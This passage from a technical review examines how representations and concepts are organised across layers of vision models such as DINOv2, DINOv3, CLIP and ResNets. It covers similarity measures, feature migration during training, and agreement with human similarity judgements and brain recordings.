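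To test CKA's sensitivity, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random weights. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

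CKA still measures how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree on average over a range of tasks, as Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. This average can be high even when the two layers' readouts for a single concept, such as "dog", disagree completely.

CKA can fail to predict whether two models will perform similarly on a particular task. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared eight vision backbones on photographs of hands and found no relation between the CKA of two models and the difference in their probe results (a rank correlation of 0.03 over 28 pairs). DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88 but differed in probe accuracy. CLIP and its newer relative SigLIP 2 had the lowest CKA, 0.41, but equivalent accuracy. Each model appears in seven of the 28 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent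 and the evidence is weaker than their number suggests, but the result is consistent with the algebra.

Newer ViTs also look less uniform than those of 2021. In *ViT-Split*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) computed CKA between the layers of DINOv2, CLIP and two other models trained on images and text. In most of them, early layers resembled one another, as did late layers, and the division between the two groups was clearest in DINOv2. These groups are similar to the two blocks of layers that Vielhaben and colleagues found using clusters of patches.

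### Nearest neighbours

Information imbalance uses only the nearest neighbour of each image. For each image, find its nearest neighbour in layer A, then find that neighbour's rank in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest image. With N images,

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

Suppose there are three photographs, and layer A arranges them mainly by background while layer B arranges them mainly by animal.

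| Pair of photographs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn, cow on a lawn | 1 | 3 |
| Dog on a lawn, dog on a sofa | 3 | 1 |
| Cow on a lawn, dog on a sofa | 4 | 4 |

In A, the nearest neighbour of the dog on the lawn is the cow, which has rank 2 in B. The nearest neighbour of each of the other two photographs is the dog on the lawn, which also has rank 1 in B. The average rank is 4/3, so Δ = 2/3 × 4/3 = 0.89. Random ranks would average 1.5 and give Δ = 1. Perfect agreement would give Δ = 2/3 with three images, because no rank can be below 1, but with thousands of images the minimum is close to 0.

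With more than three images, Δ(A → B) and Δ(B → A) can differ. If A reflects colour and shape but B reflects only colour, neighbours in A have similar colours, so they are also close in B and Δ(A → B) is low. Neighbours in B can have different shapes and therefore lie far apart in A, so Δ(B → A) is higher.

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, applied the measure to four large models, using 10,000 images. Within each model, imbalance mostly grew with the distance between layers. Between models, early, middle and late layers usually matched layers from the same stage best. This correspondence is looser than the one Raghu and colleagues found, because it rests mainly on one early, one middle and one late layer per model.

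DINOv2 showed the clearest difference in imbalance between directions. Its layers after the 33rd were the hardest for other models to predict. Imbalance from the supervised ViT to these layers was about 0.6, compared with 0.4 or less in the opposite direction. DINOv2's late neighbourhoods therefore contain most of the information in the ViT's, plus some that the ViT's lack.

### Low-level and semantic neighbours

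To find out what the neighbourhoods reflect, Mahaut and Baroni measured three properties of 2,000 images: the density of edges, the balance of red and blue, and the roughness of the texture. For each property, they kept the 100 images with the highest values, the 100 with the lowest and 100 from the middle, which gave nine low-level categories. They counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one category with it. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of neighbours did, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

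To measure semantic grouping, Mahaut and Baroni used photographs that several people had named. They scored each pair by dividing the number of names the two photographs shared by the number of different names given to either. If people called one "dog" and "puppy" and the other "dog" and "pet", the score is 1/3. They averaged this score over each of 50 images and its ten nearest neighbours.

| Model | Training objective | Parameters (millions) | Low-level grouping in late layers | Semantic grouping |
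|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | Predict the next pixel | 1,362 | Stays high | Low, with a peak in the middle layers |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 1,136 | Stays high | Rises with depth |
| ConvNeXt | Class labels | 350 | Falls | Rises with depth |
| ViT | Class labels | 304 | Falls | Rises with depth |

For example, in the early layers of every model, the nearest neighbours of one photograph of a dog were images with green, natural backgrounds, whatever their subject. In the late layers of ConvNeXt, they were dogs on lawns, logs and wooden floors. In the late layers of DINOv2, they were also dogs, but still outdoors and mostly on grass of a similar texture. This fits the result on imbalance, since colour and texture could be the extra information that the other models fail to predict.

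In iGPT, the share of low-level neighbours rose slightly to 51% in the middle layer. Linear probes on three other image collections also lost accuracy in the second half of the network, which agrees with the decline Chen and colleagues reported when they introduced the model. Yet imbalance between any two iGPT layers was at most 0.15, so neighbourhoods hardly changed while class information became easier and then harder to read out. Comparing neighbours can therefore miss changes in class information, as CKA can, because the directions with the most variance dominate the distances.

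For the same reason, Mahaut and Baroni's claim that classifiers discard low-level information is slightly too strong. A linear probe might still recover an image's colours from a layer that no longer groups images by colour. For boundaries, at least, Sanghavi's probes of a supervised ViT are consistent with the nearest-neighbour results.

### Model size and training objective

Mahaut and Baroni attribute the fate of low-level features mainly to the training objective. They argue that a classifier needs only class information, while predicting pixels requires colours and textures, and self-distillation rewards details that distinguish one image from another. They add that DINOv2 may also have room for more information because it is the largest of the four models, but their own list shows that iGPT is larger. DINOv2 may still have the widest layers.

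The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because both models that keep low-level grouping have more than three times as many parameters as either model that loses it. Mahaut and Baroni tested smaller DINOv3 models and found that size made little difference to which layers were most similar, but that result does not show whether the smaller models still group images by colour or texture.

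As noted above, boundaries remain accessible at the output of DINOv2 but mostly not at the output of Sanghavi's supervised ViT. Both models are of base size, so the training objective may explain the difference, but they were also trained on different images, which could explain it instead. A better test would count low-level neighbours in supervised and self-distilled models of the same size, trained on the same images.

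### The uneven ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt also changed less smoothly than the other models. Imbalance measured from its middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. Mahaut and Baroni suspected that class information also rose and fell across layers, so they trained a separate linear probe for each ImageNet class at every layer. For "pizza", an extreme case, accuracy reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then repeatedly jumped back up. The best layers also differed between classes. They concluded that ConvNeXt's layers specialise in different subjects.

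The test sets were too small to support that conclusion. Mahaut and Baroni trained the probes on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, and held out 10% for testing, or about five images per class. If a test used five images of pizza and five other images, a single mistake would change the accuracy by ten points. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be about 13 points, so the best layer for a class would depend heavily on chance.

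But chance is not the whole explanation. The supervised ViT and iGPT had much smoother curves on the same test, though small test sets should affect them too. The imbalance scores were also uneven, even though they did not depend on only a few images. When Mahaut and Baroni repeated that analysis with up to 100,000 images, ConvNeXt remained the least smooth model. The curves were much smoother when they trained one probe to distinguish all the classes in other datasets, but averaging over many classes would smooth the curves even if individual classes did become easier and harder to distinguish from layer to layer.

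Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the unevenness comes from convolution, because each layer can combine only nearby values. Their additional experiments show that training matters too. A ConvNeXt trained with DINOv3's objective was markedly smoother than the supervised ConvNeXts, and so was ConvNeXt V2, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Neither was as smooth as the ViTs, so architecture may still contribute. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the amount of training data differed and ConvNeXt V2 has an extra normalisation step.

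### Phases that a few repeated blocks can imitate

Similar activations do not prove that two layers perform similar operations. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether layers perform similar operations by trying to replace many of them with a few repeated ones. They first measured the cosine similarity between each token's representations at different layers. In a wide range of ViTs, the layers formed a few contiguous phases, with high similarity inside each phase and lower similarity across its borders.

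Jacobs and colleagues placed the borders between phases to maximize the average similarity within phases. For the 12-block DINOv2-Base, the best division into two phases was layers 1 to 7 and layers 8 to 12. The procedure always returns as many phases as the researcher requests, so it cannot by itself show that a network has exactly two.

They then trained one new transformer block for each phase. In the two-phase version, the network applies the first block seven times and the second five times, and each application has to reproduce the activations of the corresponding DINOv2 layer. During early training, the blocks received DINOv2's true activations as input. Later they had to work from their own previous outputs, so that they learned to cope with accumulated errors. Linear readouts from the final layer gave these results:

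| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mean IoU) | Scene-depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6% | 0.648 |
| Three repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0% | 0.618 |
| Four repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6% | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-Small | 80.9% | 44.6% | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-Base (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5% | 0.578 |

Two blocks recover 96% of the original's classification accuracy but only 83% of its segmentation score. Two blocks also beat DINOv2-Small on classification, but even four fall short of it on segmentation and scene depth. Concepts tied to particular patches therefore seem to depend more than the whole-image class on differences between successive layers.

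Each time a block is applied, it also receives the number of the layer it has to imitate and rescales its outputs accordingly, so the repetitions are not quite identical. In the three-block version, this adjustment added 2.5 points of accuracy at an intermediate stage of development.

In a more direct experiment on the original network, Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2-Base with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copies came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from a different one. This is good evidence that layers within a phase do similar work, but those layers are also closer together on average, so distance could account for part of the effect. Swapping layers 7 and 8, which are adjacent but in different phases, would help separate the two explanations.

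In small experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that repeated blocks could imitate untrained ViTs even more closely than trained ones, so the success of the repeated blocks doesn't prove that training creates the phases. Some of the similarity between layers must come from the architecture. Training also contributes, since ViTs whose layers were randomly skipped during training ended up with more similar layers and were easier to imitate.

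Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a ViT that applies a single block 12 times. At base size, it reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary ViT trained the same way. At small size, where tokens have 384 numbers instead of 768, it reached only 68.1%, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary ViT. Repeating one block therefore works well only if the tokens are wide enough.

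This network still goes through stages. CKA between its steps falls as they get further apart, and accuracy stays low until about the sixth step, then climbs sharply. Attention from the CLS token falls on the main object most reliably around the middle steps, before accuracy peaks. Byra and colleagues also generated images that strongly activated three neurons at different steps, and found that these neurons responded to simple periodic textures early on and to more structured patterns later. Three neurons judged by eye are only an illustration, but they show how features could progress from simple to complex without separate weights for each layer, because the same weights act on tokens that earlier steps have changed.

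### The late turn of the CLS token

Jacobs and colleagues also measured how fast each kind of token changes direction in DINOv2-Giant. Token vectors grow longer with depth, so they scaled each one to length 1 and computed the angle between its directions at successive layers. Patch tokens turned at a moderate rate, while the CLS token turned sharply near the end of the network. The rate often changed abruptly at the borders between phases.

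The late turn matches what Raghu and colleagues found in supervised ViTs. It is also consistent with Huang and Chang's patching experiments, where copying the CLS token had a late effect. In such models, a concept can appear at a later layer when probed on the CLS token than when probed on the patch tokens.

Patch tokens do almost the opposite in the last phase. Their updates become more alike across patches and occupy only about six effective directions. When Jacobs and colleagues added a small random disturbance to a patch token, it changed the token's final direction less the later they added it. For the CLS token, late disturbances had a larger effect. The last blocks therefore seem to add little that is specific to individual patches, which may be one reason exact patch position becomes hard to recover from the late layers of DINOv2.

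## How concepts settle into layers during training

The layer positions reported so far come from networks that had finished training. A ResNet's architecture rules out some positions, such as stage 1 for a large dog, but many concepts could become readable at any of several layers. A concept might stay at the layer where the network first learns it or move to another as training continues.

In an early study of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues labelled the units of the last convolutional layer at many points during training. Detectors for parts and objects began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. They did not start out as texture or material detectors, but some units changed concept. One switched from roads to cars, and another from roads to aeroplanes. Because each unit belongs to a fixed layer, these labels show when that layer acquires a concept, but not whether the concept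 could already be read from another layer.

### Feature complexity in a ResNet

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured how early in a ResNet-50 each of 10,000 features becomes readable. They trained the network on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and extracted the features from the activations just before the classifier. For this they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which has the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative numbers in the features' directions or strengths.

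They then fitted a linear probe for each feature z at n layers of the network. The complexity of the feature is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σₗ Var(z) · R²ₗ

where R²ₗ measures how well the probe at layer l predicts the feature's value. If the variance of z is 1, K is simply 1 minus the average R². With four layers, a feature with R² values of 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 has a complexity of 0.1. One with values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 has a complexity of 0.65. Because K is an average, it does not identify the layer where a feature appears, and a gradual rise in R² can give the same score as a sudden one.

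To see what these scores mean, Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them.

| Complexity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | Low-resolution images, people, trademarks |
| High | Ears, curves, whiskers, insect legs |

Colours and simple patterns come first, as in the studies of single units, but complexity does not depend only on the size of the thing detected. The clusters for whiskers and insect legs were the most complex, even though these features are small. Fel and colleagues point out that vision models also have trouble tracing thin, thread-like structures in other tasks.

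The position of curves is surprising, since sparse autoencoders found curve detectors in the second layer of a supervised ViT. But the ResNet's curve features come from the end of the network, and a probe has to predict their exact values. They may respond to something more complex than a curved edge.

### Simple features and skip connections

Each ResNet block adds a correction to its skip connection. Fel and colleagues used CKA to compare both parts with the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features. From about the third block onwards, the skip connection contained nearly all the information about the simple features. Information about the complex features built up gradually in both parts. Linear probes on a different ResNet-50 showed the same trend.

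The result for the skip connection follows largely from the definition of complexity, because a feature counts as simple if probes can recover it from early outputs, and the skip connection contains the previous block's output. The corrections are more informative. In the repeat, corrections from deeper blocks contained less information about simple features, which suggests that later blocks mostly pass these features on without recomputing them. Cutting skip connections and measuring which features fail to reach the end of the network would test this more directly.

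### Learning time and importance

Features that become readable late in the network also tend to develop late in training. At every epoch, Fel and colleagues tested how well each feature's end-of-training values could be read from the last layer before the classifier. The correlation between a feature's complexity and the time it took to become readable was close to 0.5, so complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing.

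The researchers also measured each feature's importance, defined as the average size of its contribution to the class score. After one epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, simple features tended to be more important. Complex features still mattered as a group, because accuracy fell noticeably as the researchers removed more of them.

Scale could explain some of the link between simplicity and importance. Fel and colleagues assume that each feature has a variance of about 1. If a rarely active feature has a lower variance, its complexity score rises, while its average contribution to the class score is small. But the same arithmetic applied after the first epoch, when the link was absent, so scale is unlikely to explain all of it.

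The average complexity of all features rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while the average for the most important 1% fell during training. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling closer to the input. But they extracted a new set of features at each epoch and did not match features between sets. If whiskers were important at epoch 10 and a simpler feature such as grass was important at epoch 90, the average complexity of important features would fall even if neither feature had moved to a different layer.

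Class information also tends to settle early. In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At each layer, they checked whether each training image's representation was closest to the average for its own class. In networks with at least eight hidden layers, this was true of nearly all images from about the eighth layer onwards, however many layers followed. Layer 8 is at a relative depth of 0.8 in a 10-layer network but 0.5 in a 16-layer one, so relative depth can be misleading when networks have very different numbers of layers.

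The task affects the position too. When Galanti and colleagues trained a 10-layer network with correct labels, the fifth layer was the first to place 98% of training images correctly. When they replaced 10% or 25% of the labels with random ones, the sixth layer was the first to do so.

### Following features through a vision transformer

Finding out whether individual features move between layers during training requires identifying the same feature at different layers and epochs. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues attempted this in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small 12-block ViT on ImageNet for 300 epochs and saved checkpoints along the way. For each layer of each checkpoint, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 features on the CLS tokens.

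They then took a feature from one layer at one epoch and looked for it in every other combination of layer and epoch. They measured the match with two scores, both based on the rank correlation between activations across the same images.

- The fixed score applies the reference autoencoder to the activations at the other point. It tests whether the same readout still works, but it can miss a feature whose direction has changed.
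- The independent score compares the feature with every feature of the autoencoder trained at the other point and keeps the best match. It allows the direction to change, but it works only if both autoencoders have learned the feature.

Järve and colleagues use the higher of the two, so that a feature does not seem to vanish when one method fails. This makes false matches more likely. For example, a feature for terriers might match one for dogs in general if the second autoencoder has no terrier feature.

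Migration here means a change in the layer where a feature is most detectable. A feature's position is the average position of all layers whose score is more than half as far from the reference point as the feature's best score, with somewhat more weight on higher-scoring layers. A feature has migrated if its position differs by more than one layer between the first and last 5% of the epochs in which it is active. Features spread over many layers do not count.

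This calculation can count a feature as having migrated even if it remains detectable at its original layer. Suppose a feature is detectable only at layer 9 in the first half of training and equally detectable at layers 6 to 9 in the second half. Its average position moves from 9 to 7.5, and it is still concentrated enough to count. This is likely to happen in a ViT because the residual stream can carry a feature computed at layer 6 on to layer 9.

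Most features that migrated did so early in training, mainly towards earlier layers. At most 4% of features moved deeper at any reference point. Where migration was strongest, features moved an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. Most features from epoch 1 moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3.

The features also became more specific. In a sample from several layers, 70 of the 825 active features at epoch 1 responded mainly to one ImageNet class, compared with 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300. This fits the late arrival of complex features in the ResNet. Whether a feature was specific to a class had no notable relation to how it migrated.

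Järve and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mixed 10, a set of about 77,000 ImageNet images in ten broad classes. The overall pattern was similar, but the features that moved to earlier layers came mostly from early layers on ImageNet and from later layers on Mixed 10. They acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because the labels and the size of the test set also differ. The amount of training differs too, since with their batch sizes an epoch is about 626 training steps on ImageNet and 151 on Mixed 10.

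### Which layers settle first

In the ViT, features from deep layers settled into a stable position sooner than those from shallow layers, and more of them did so. Older studies of convolutional networks found the opposite order. According to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the lower layers converged within a few epochs, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50. In *SVCCA* (2017), Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues compared each layer with its final state and also found that layers near the input generally settled first.

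The two orders can both be correct, because a feature can keep its position while the rest of its layer changes. In the ViT, features found in middle and deep layers early in training tended to be short-lived. Deep layers could therefore be the last to reach their final content even if their later features rarely move.

The training recipe could also explain this. Järve and colleagues scaled the learning rate by a factor of 0.75 per layer. In the usual form of this technique, the first of 12 blocks learns at 0.75¹¹, or about 4%, of the rate of the last. Early blocks could settle later for that reason alone. Their slower learning could also cause migration towards the input, if late blocks learn a feature first and early blocks catch up. Repeating the experiment with one learning rate for all layers would test this.

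Architecture may also affect the order in which layers settle. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) followed a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 for up to 4,000 epochs, comparing each layer with itself at different points in training. The layers changed in step with one another in the ViT but not in the ResNet. They attribute this to the strong effect of skip connections in ViTs. If they are right, there is less reason to expect a ViT to settle from the bottom up.

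Whole-layer comparisons also support the early timing of migration. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) trained a small ViT on 100 ImageNet classes and found that the similarity between the CLS tokens of different layers dropped quickly at the start of training, then levelled off.

Of these networks, only DINOv3 was trained without labels, and the evidence on it is indirect. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports that the match between the order of DINOv3's layers and the timing of human brain responses reached half its final strength after about 0.7% of training.

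### Earlier computation or earlier readability

Fel and colleagues averaged over a new set of features at each epoch and found that average complexity rose in the ResNet. Järve and colleagues followed existing features in the ViT and found that they moved towards the input. These results are compatible, since both would occur in a network that keeps learning complex features while its older features become readable in earlier layers.

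The size of the effect cannot be compared between the two architectures. Complexity describes features at the end of a ResNet and averages probe results over its layers. Migration describes features on the CLS token at any layer of a ViT, so it misses features found only in the patch tokens. Neither study followed a labelled concept such as "striped" through training, although a linear probe at each epoch and layer could do so.

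The migration results also depend on the autoencoders. Järve and colleagues trained each one only once and stopped after 150 epochs, before full convergence. Reconstruction was worse in deep layers and late in training, which could make features there harder to match. Each autoencoder keeps an average of 32 of its 960 features per image, so a typical feature is zero for about 97% of images, and rank correlations can be unreliable with so many ties. The researchers also chose the cutoffs for migration and stability, and they do not claim that these are the only reasonable ones.

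Training one dictionary on several saved copies of a network would remove the need to match separate autoencoders. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* does this for language models and finds that more complex patterns emerge later in training.

A better match at an earlier layer could also mean only that a feature has become more prominent there. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks trained to compute several features of their input represented some much more strongly than others, even after learning all of them. The differences depended partly on the features' complexity and the order in which they were learned. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that the gap between an easy and a hard feature narrows if the network learns the hard one first. An autoencoder trained to minimise reconstruction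 error will find a strongly represented feature more easily, so a change in strength could look like a change of layer.

Even a genuine shift towards the input has several possible causes. An earlier block may have learned to compute the feature, or it may already have held the information in a form that a linear readout could not recover. In a ViT, the patch tokens may also have carried the feature all along, and attention may now copy it to the CLS token at an earlier layer. Tracking the patch tokens as well would help identify this last case. To find out when the network begins to use the feature at the earlier layer, researchers could remove it there at several points in training and measure the effect on the class score.

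## Agreement with human judgements, word meanings and brain responses

Most tests of semantic alignment so far have relied on ImageNet's labels or on WordNet. Other tests compare a model's representations with people's judgements of which objects are alike, the meanings of written words, or recordings of brain activity. Agreement with similarity judgements and word meanings is highest near the output, while the layer that best matches brain activity depends on the brain region and on when the activity is recorded.

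### Which object is the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. The photographs come from THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. According to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), 12,340 people have contributed 4.70 million answers.

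For each layer, the odd one out is the image outside the pair whose activation vectors have the highest cosine similarity. The score is the share of triplets in which this image matches the person's choice. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Because people disagree with one another, no method can score much above 67.2%, an estimate based on 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, scored dozens of networks on an earlier set of 1.46 million answers. The scores barely correlated with ImageNet accuracy (0.099). Architecture and size also had little effect, but the training objective and data did matter. The last column of this table gives the score after a linear transformation fitted to people's answers.

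| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out score | After linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, class labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR (no labels) | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins (no labels) | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |

In the networks whose layers were compared, earlier layers matched human judgements less well than the top ones. In networks trained with the ordinary classification loss, the class scores matched better than the layer just before them, but with other training objectives the layer before was often better. For ImageNet classifiers, the table uses the better of these two layers, which gives AlexNet a slight advantage over networks scored at only one.

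A layer can separate categories and still give the wrong answer. Suppose, for example, that the first number in each vector encodes colour and the second encodes whether the object is an animal.

| Photograph | Original vector | Colour divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) |
| Grey cat | (−3, 1) | (−0.3, 1) |
| Brown teapot | (3, −1) | (0.3, −1) |

A linear probe can separate the animals from the teapot perfectly using the second number in each vector. But in the original vectors, the dog has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the teapot and −0.8 with the cat, which makes the cat the odd one out in this layer. When colour is given less weight, the similarity between the dog and the cat becomes 0.83, and the teapot becomes the odd one out.

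Muttenthaler and colleagues learned such a reweighting from people's answers. If W is the transformation and xᵢ is the vector for image i, the new similarity is Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ). A softmax over the three similarities gives the probability that a person picks each pair. They fitted W to make the observed answers as likely as possible while keeping its weights small. The test used only objects absent from training, so memorised pairings could not raise the score. CLIP's score rose from 39% to 81% of the way between guessing and the ceiling. Much of the information people use was therefore linearly accessible in CLIP, but other properties dominated the raw similarities. The same transformations improved agreement with two other datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

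Muttenthaler and colleagues report the transformation only for top layers, so the lower raw scores of earlier layers may mean only that the relevant information has less weight there, not that it is missing.

Neural collapse would be a more serious problem, because no linear transformation could fully repair it. Full collapse makes all classes equally similar, so the similarities among three objects from different classes would always tie. The layer would then do no better than guessing at picking the odd one out, even if the network classified every image correctly. A transformation could pull chosen classes together, but the collapsed layer would contain no information about where to put a class that was absent from the odd-one-out training data.

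The networks in this comparison predate DINOv2 and DINOv3. The result also holds for only one kind of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that when people judge how closely a distorted picture resembles the original, intermediate layers of small networks match their judgements best. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats coarse, semantic similarity and fine, visual similarity as separate standards.

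### Words printed on photographs

Photographs of related objects often look alike, so a network can group them partly by appearance. Written words are a stricter test because related words, such as "germany" and "berlin", can look nothing alike. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the representations of printed words reflect their meanings, using a direction computed for each word.

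1. Print the word w on 96 photographs that contain no other text, using a range of fonts, sizes, colours and positions.
2. Make a control for each picture by replacing the letters with a scrambled patch in the same place and colour. The scrambling keeps roughly the same mix of fine and coarse detail but shifts it around at random, which destroys the letter shapes.
3. Subtract the network's output for each control from its output for the word, and average over the photographs.
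4. Subtract the average of these differences over the whole vocabulary V of 1,561 words, names and made-up words.

If xₛ + w is photograph s with the word and xₛ + w̃ₛ is its control, the direction is

τ_w = d_w − (1/|V|) Σᵥ dᵥ, where d_w = (1/96) Σₛ [f(xₛ + w) − f(xₛ + w̃ₛ)]

Step 3 removes most of the effect of the background and the printing. Step 4 removes what all the words have in common, which across 14 models made up a median of 88% of the squared length of the differences. The output f was the CLS token after the last block, except in SigLIP 2, which has no CLS token, where f was the average of the patch tokens.

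Gjølbye and colleagues then looked at each word's ten nearest neighbours. For 384 nouns in six categories, such as animals and food, they counted the neighbours from the same category. For 60 countries, they checked whether the capital was among the ten. They also compared the directions of 200 class names with the average representations of photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes, to see whether the direction for "tiger", for example, was close to the average for tiger photographs.

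| Model | Noun neighbours in the same category | Capital in the top ten | Pictured class in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-Base | 19.4% | 0% | 1.0% |
| DINOv3-Large | 22.3% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| DINOv3-H | 26.9% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 18.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| CLIP-Base | 29.7% | 55.0% | 85.5% |
| Untrained ViT | 18.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The two largest DINOv3 models come close to CLIP on nouns and capitals, although they trained without captions. DINOv2 largely lacks this ability. Size alone can't explain the difference, because DINOv2-Giant has more than a billion parameters but scores no better than an untrained network. Spelling can't explain it either, because related words shared hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length.

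DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, which often contain text. The model may learn to associate a word with the scene around it or with other words in the same image, but Gjølbye and colleagues could not establish the source of these associations. They also could not explain why DINOv3-H links words to pictures better than DINOv3-7B, the model it was trained to imitate. Both models capture word meaning only to a limited extent. A synonym was among a word's ten nearest words only 6% and 10% of the time, compared with about 70% for language models given the same words as text.

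The three relations appear at different depths in DINOv3-H:

| Relative depth | Noun neighbours in the same category | Capital in the top ten | Pictured class in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 18.1% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.56 | 19.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.67 | 21.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.77 | 21.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| 1.00 | 26.9% | 60.0% | 64.5% |

Nouns begin to group by category in the middle layers, as they also do in DINOv3-7B, CLIP and SigLIP 2. The early rise is small, and in DINOv3-H the lead over an untrained network exceeds two standard errors only from a depth of 0.90. The score for capitals rises sharply at the last two depths in both large DINOv3 models and at the last depth in CLIP. In DINOv3-H, the link between a word and its picture appears almost entirely within the last four of the 32 blocks.

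The scoring exaggerates how suddenly capitals appear. A capital that moved from 800th to 11th place among a country's neighbours would still count as a failure, whereas the noun score can rise gradually as single neighbours change. Using the CLS token may also make the link between words and pictures appear later, since this token changes direction late in several ViTs. In SigLIP 2, where Gjølbye and colleagues averaged the patch tokens instead, 46.5% of words had their pictured class in the top ten at the next-to-last depth and 63.0% did at the last. But SigLIP 2 also had a different training objective, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the token.

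### Layers and regions of the brain

The visual cortex processes an image in stages. V1, an area at the back of the brain, responds to simple features such as the orientation of edges, and later areas respond to more complex shapes and to objects. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows where activity occurs but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) and electroencephalography (EEG) track activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it poorly.

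Güçlü and van Gerven found in 2015 that the layers of convolutional networks corresponded roughly to these stages, according to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026). Lower layers corresponded to areas V1 to V3, and deeper layers to V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) compares networks with the brain using tables of how different every pair of 118 images is, with one table for each layer, each brain region and each millisecond. This method is much like CKA, and its result depends on how much weight a layer gives each property.

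*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* instead uses ridge regression, which can reweight the properties, to predict brain responses from a layer's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to held-out images. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who each saw 10,000 scenes, and the MEG recordings came from four people who saw photographs of objects.

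For each brain location, the researchers found which of 22 layers of DINOv3 predicted its responses best. Early layers tended to be best for V1, and late layers for higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. A location's distance from V1 had a correlation of 0.38 with its best layer, so distance accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The correlation may be weakened by the use of distance, which is a crude measure of a region's place in the hierarchy. Layer order corresponded much more closely to the timing of MEG responses, with early layers matching the earliest responses and late layers the latest. The correlation between layer order and timing is given as 0.96 in the main text but 0.84 in a figure caption.

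Both correlations were negative at the start of training, when the deepest layers best predicted the fast, simple responses. The order therefore comes from training. Models trained on satellite or microscope images also moved towards the brain's order, but ended up less similar to the brain than models trained on ordinary photographs. All the models belonged to the DINOv3 family, so the result may not hold for other training objectives.

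Picking the best layer separately for each brain region ignores whether the matches are consistent with each other. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) matches all layers and regions at once and still finds that early layers tend to pair with early regions and deep layers with later ones.

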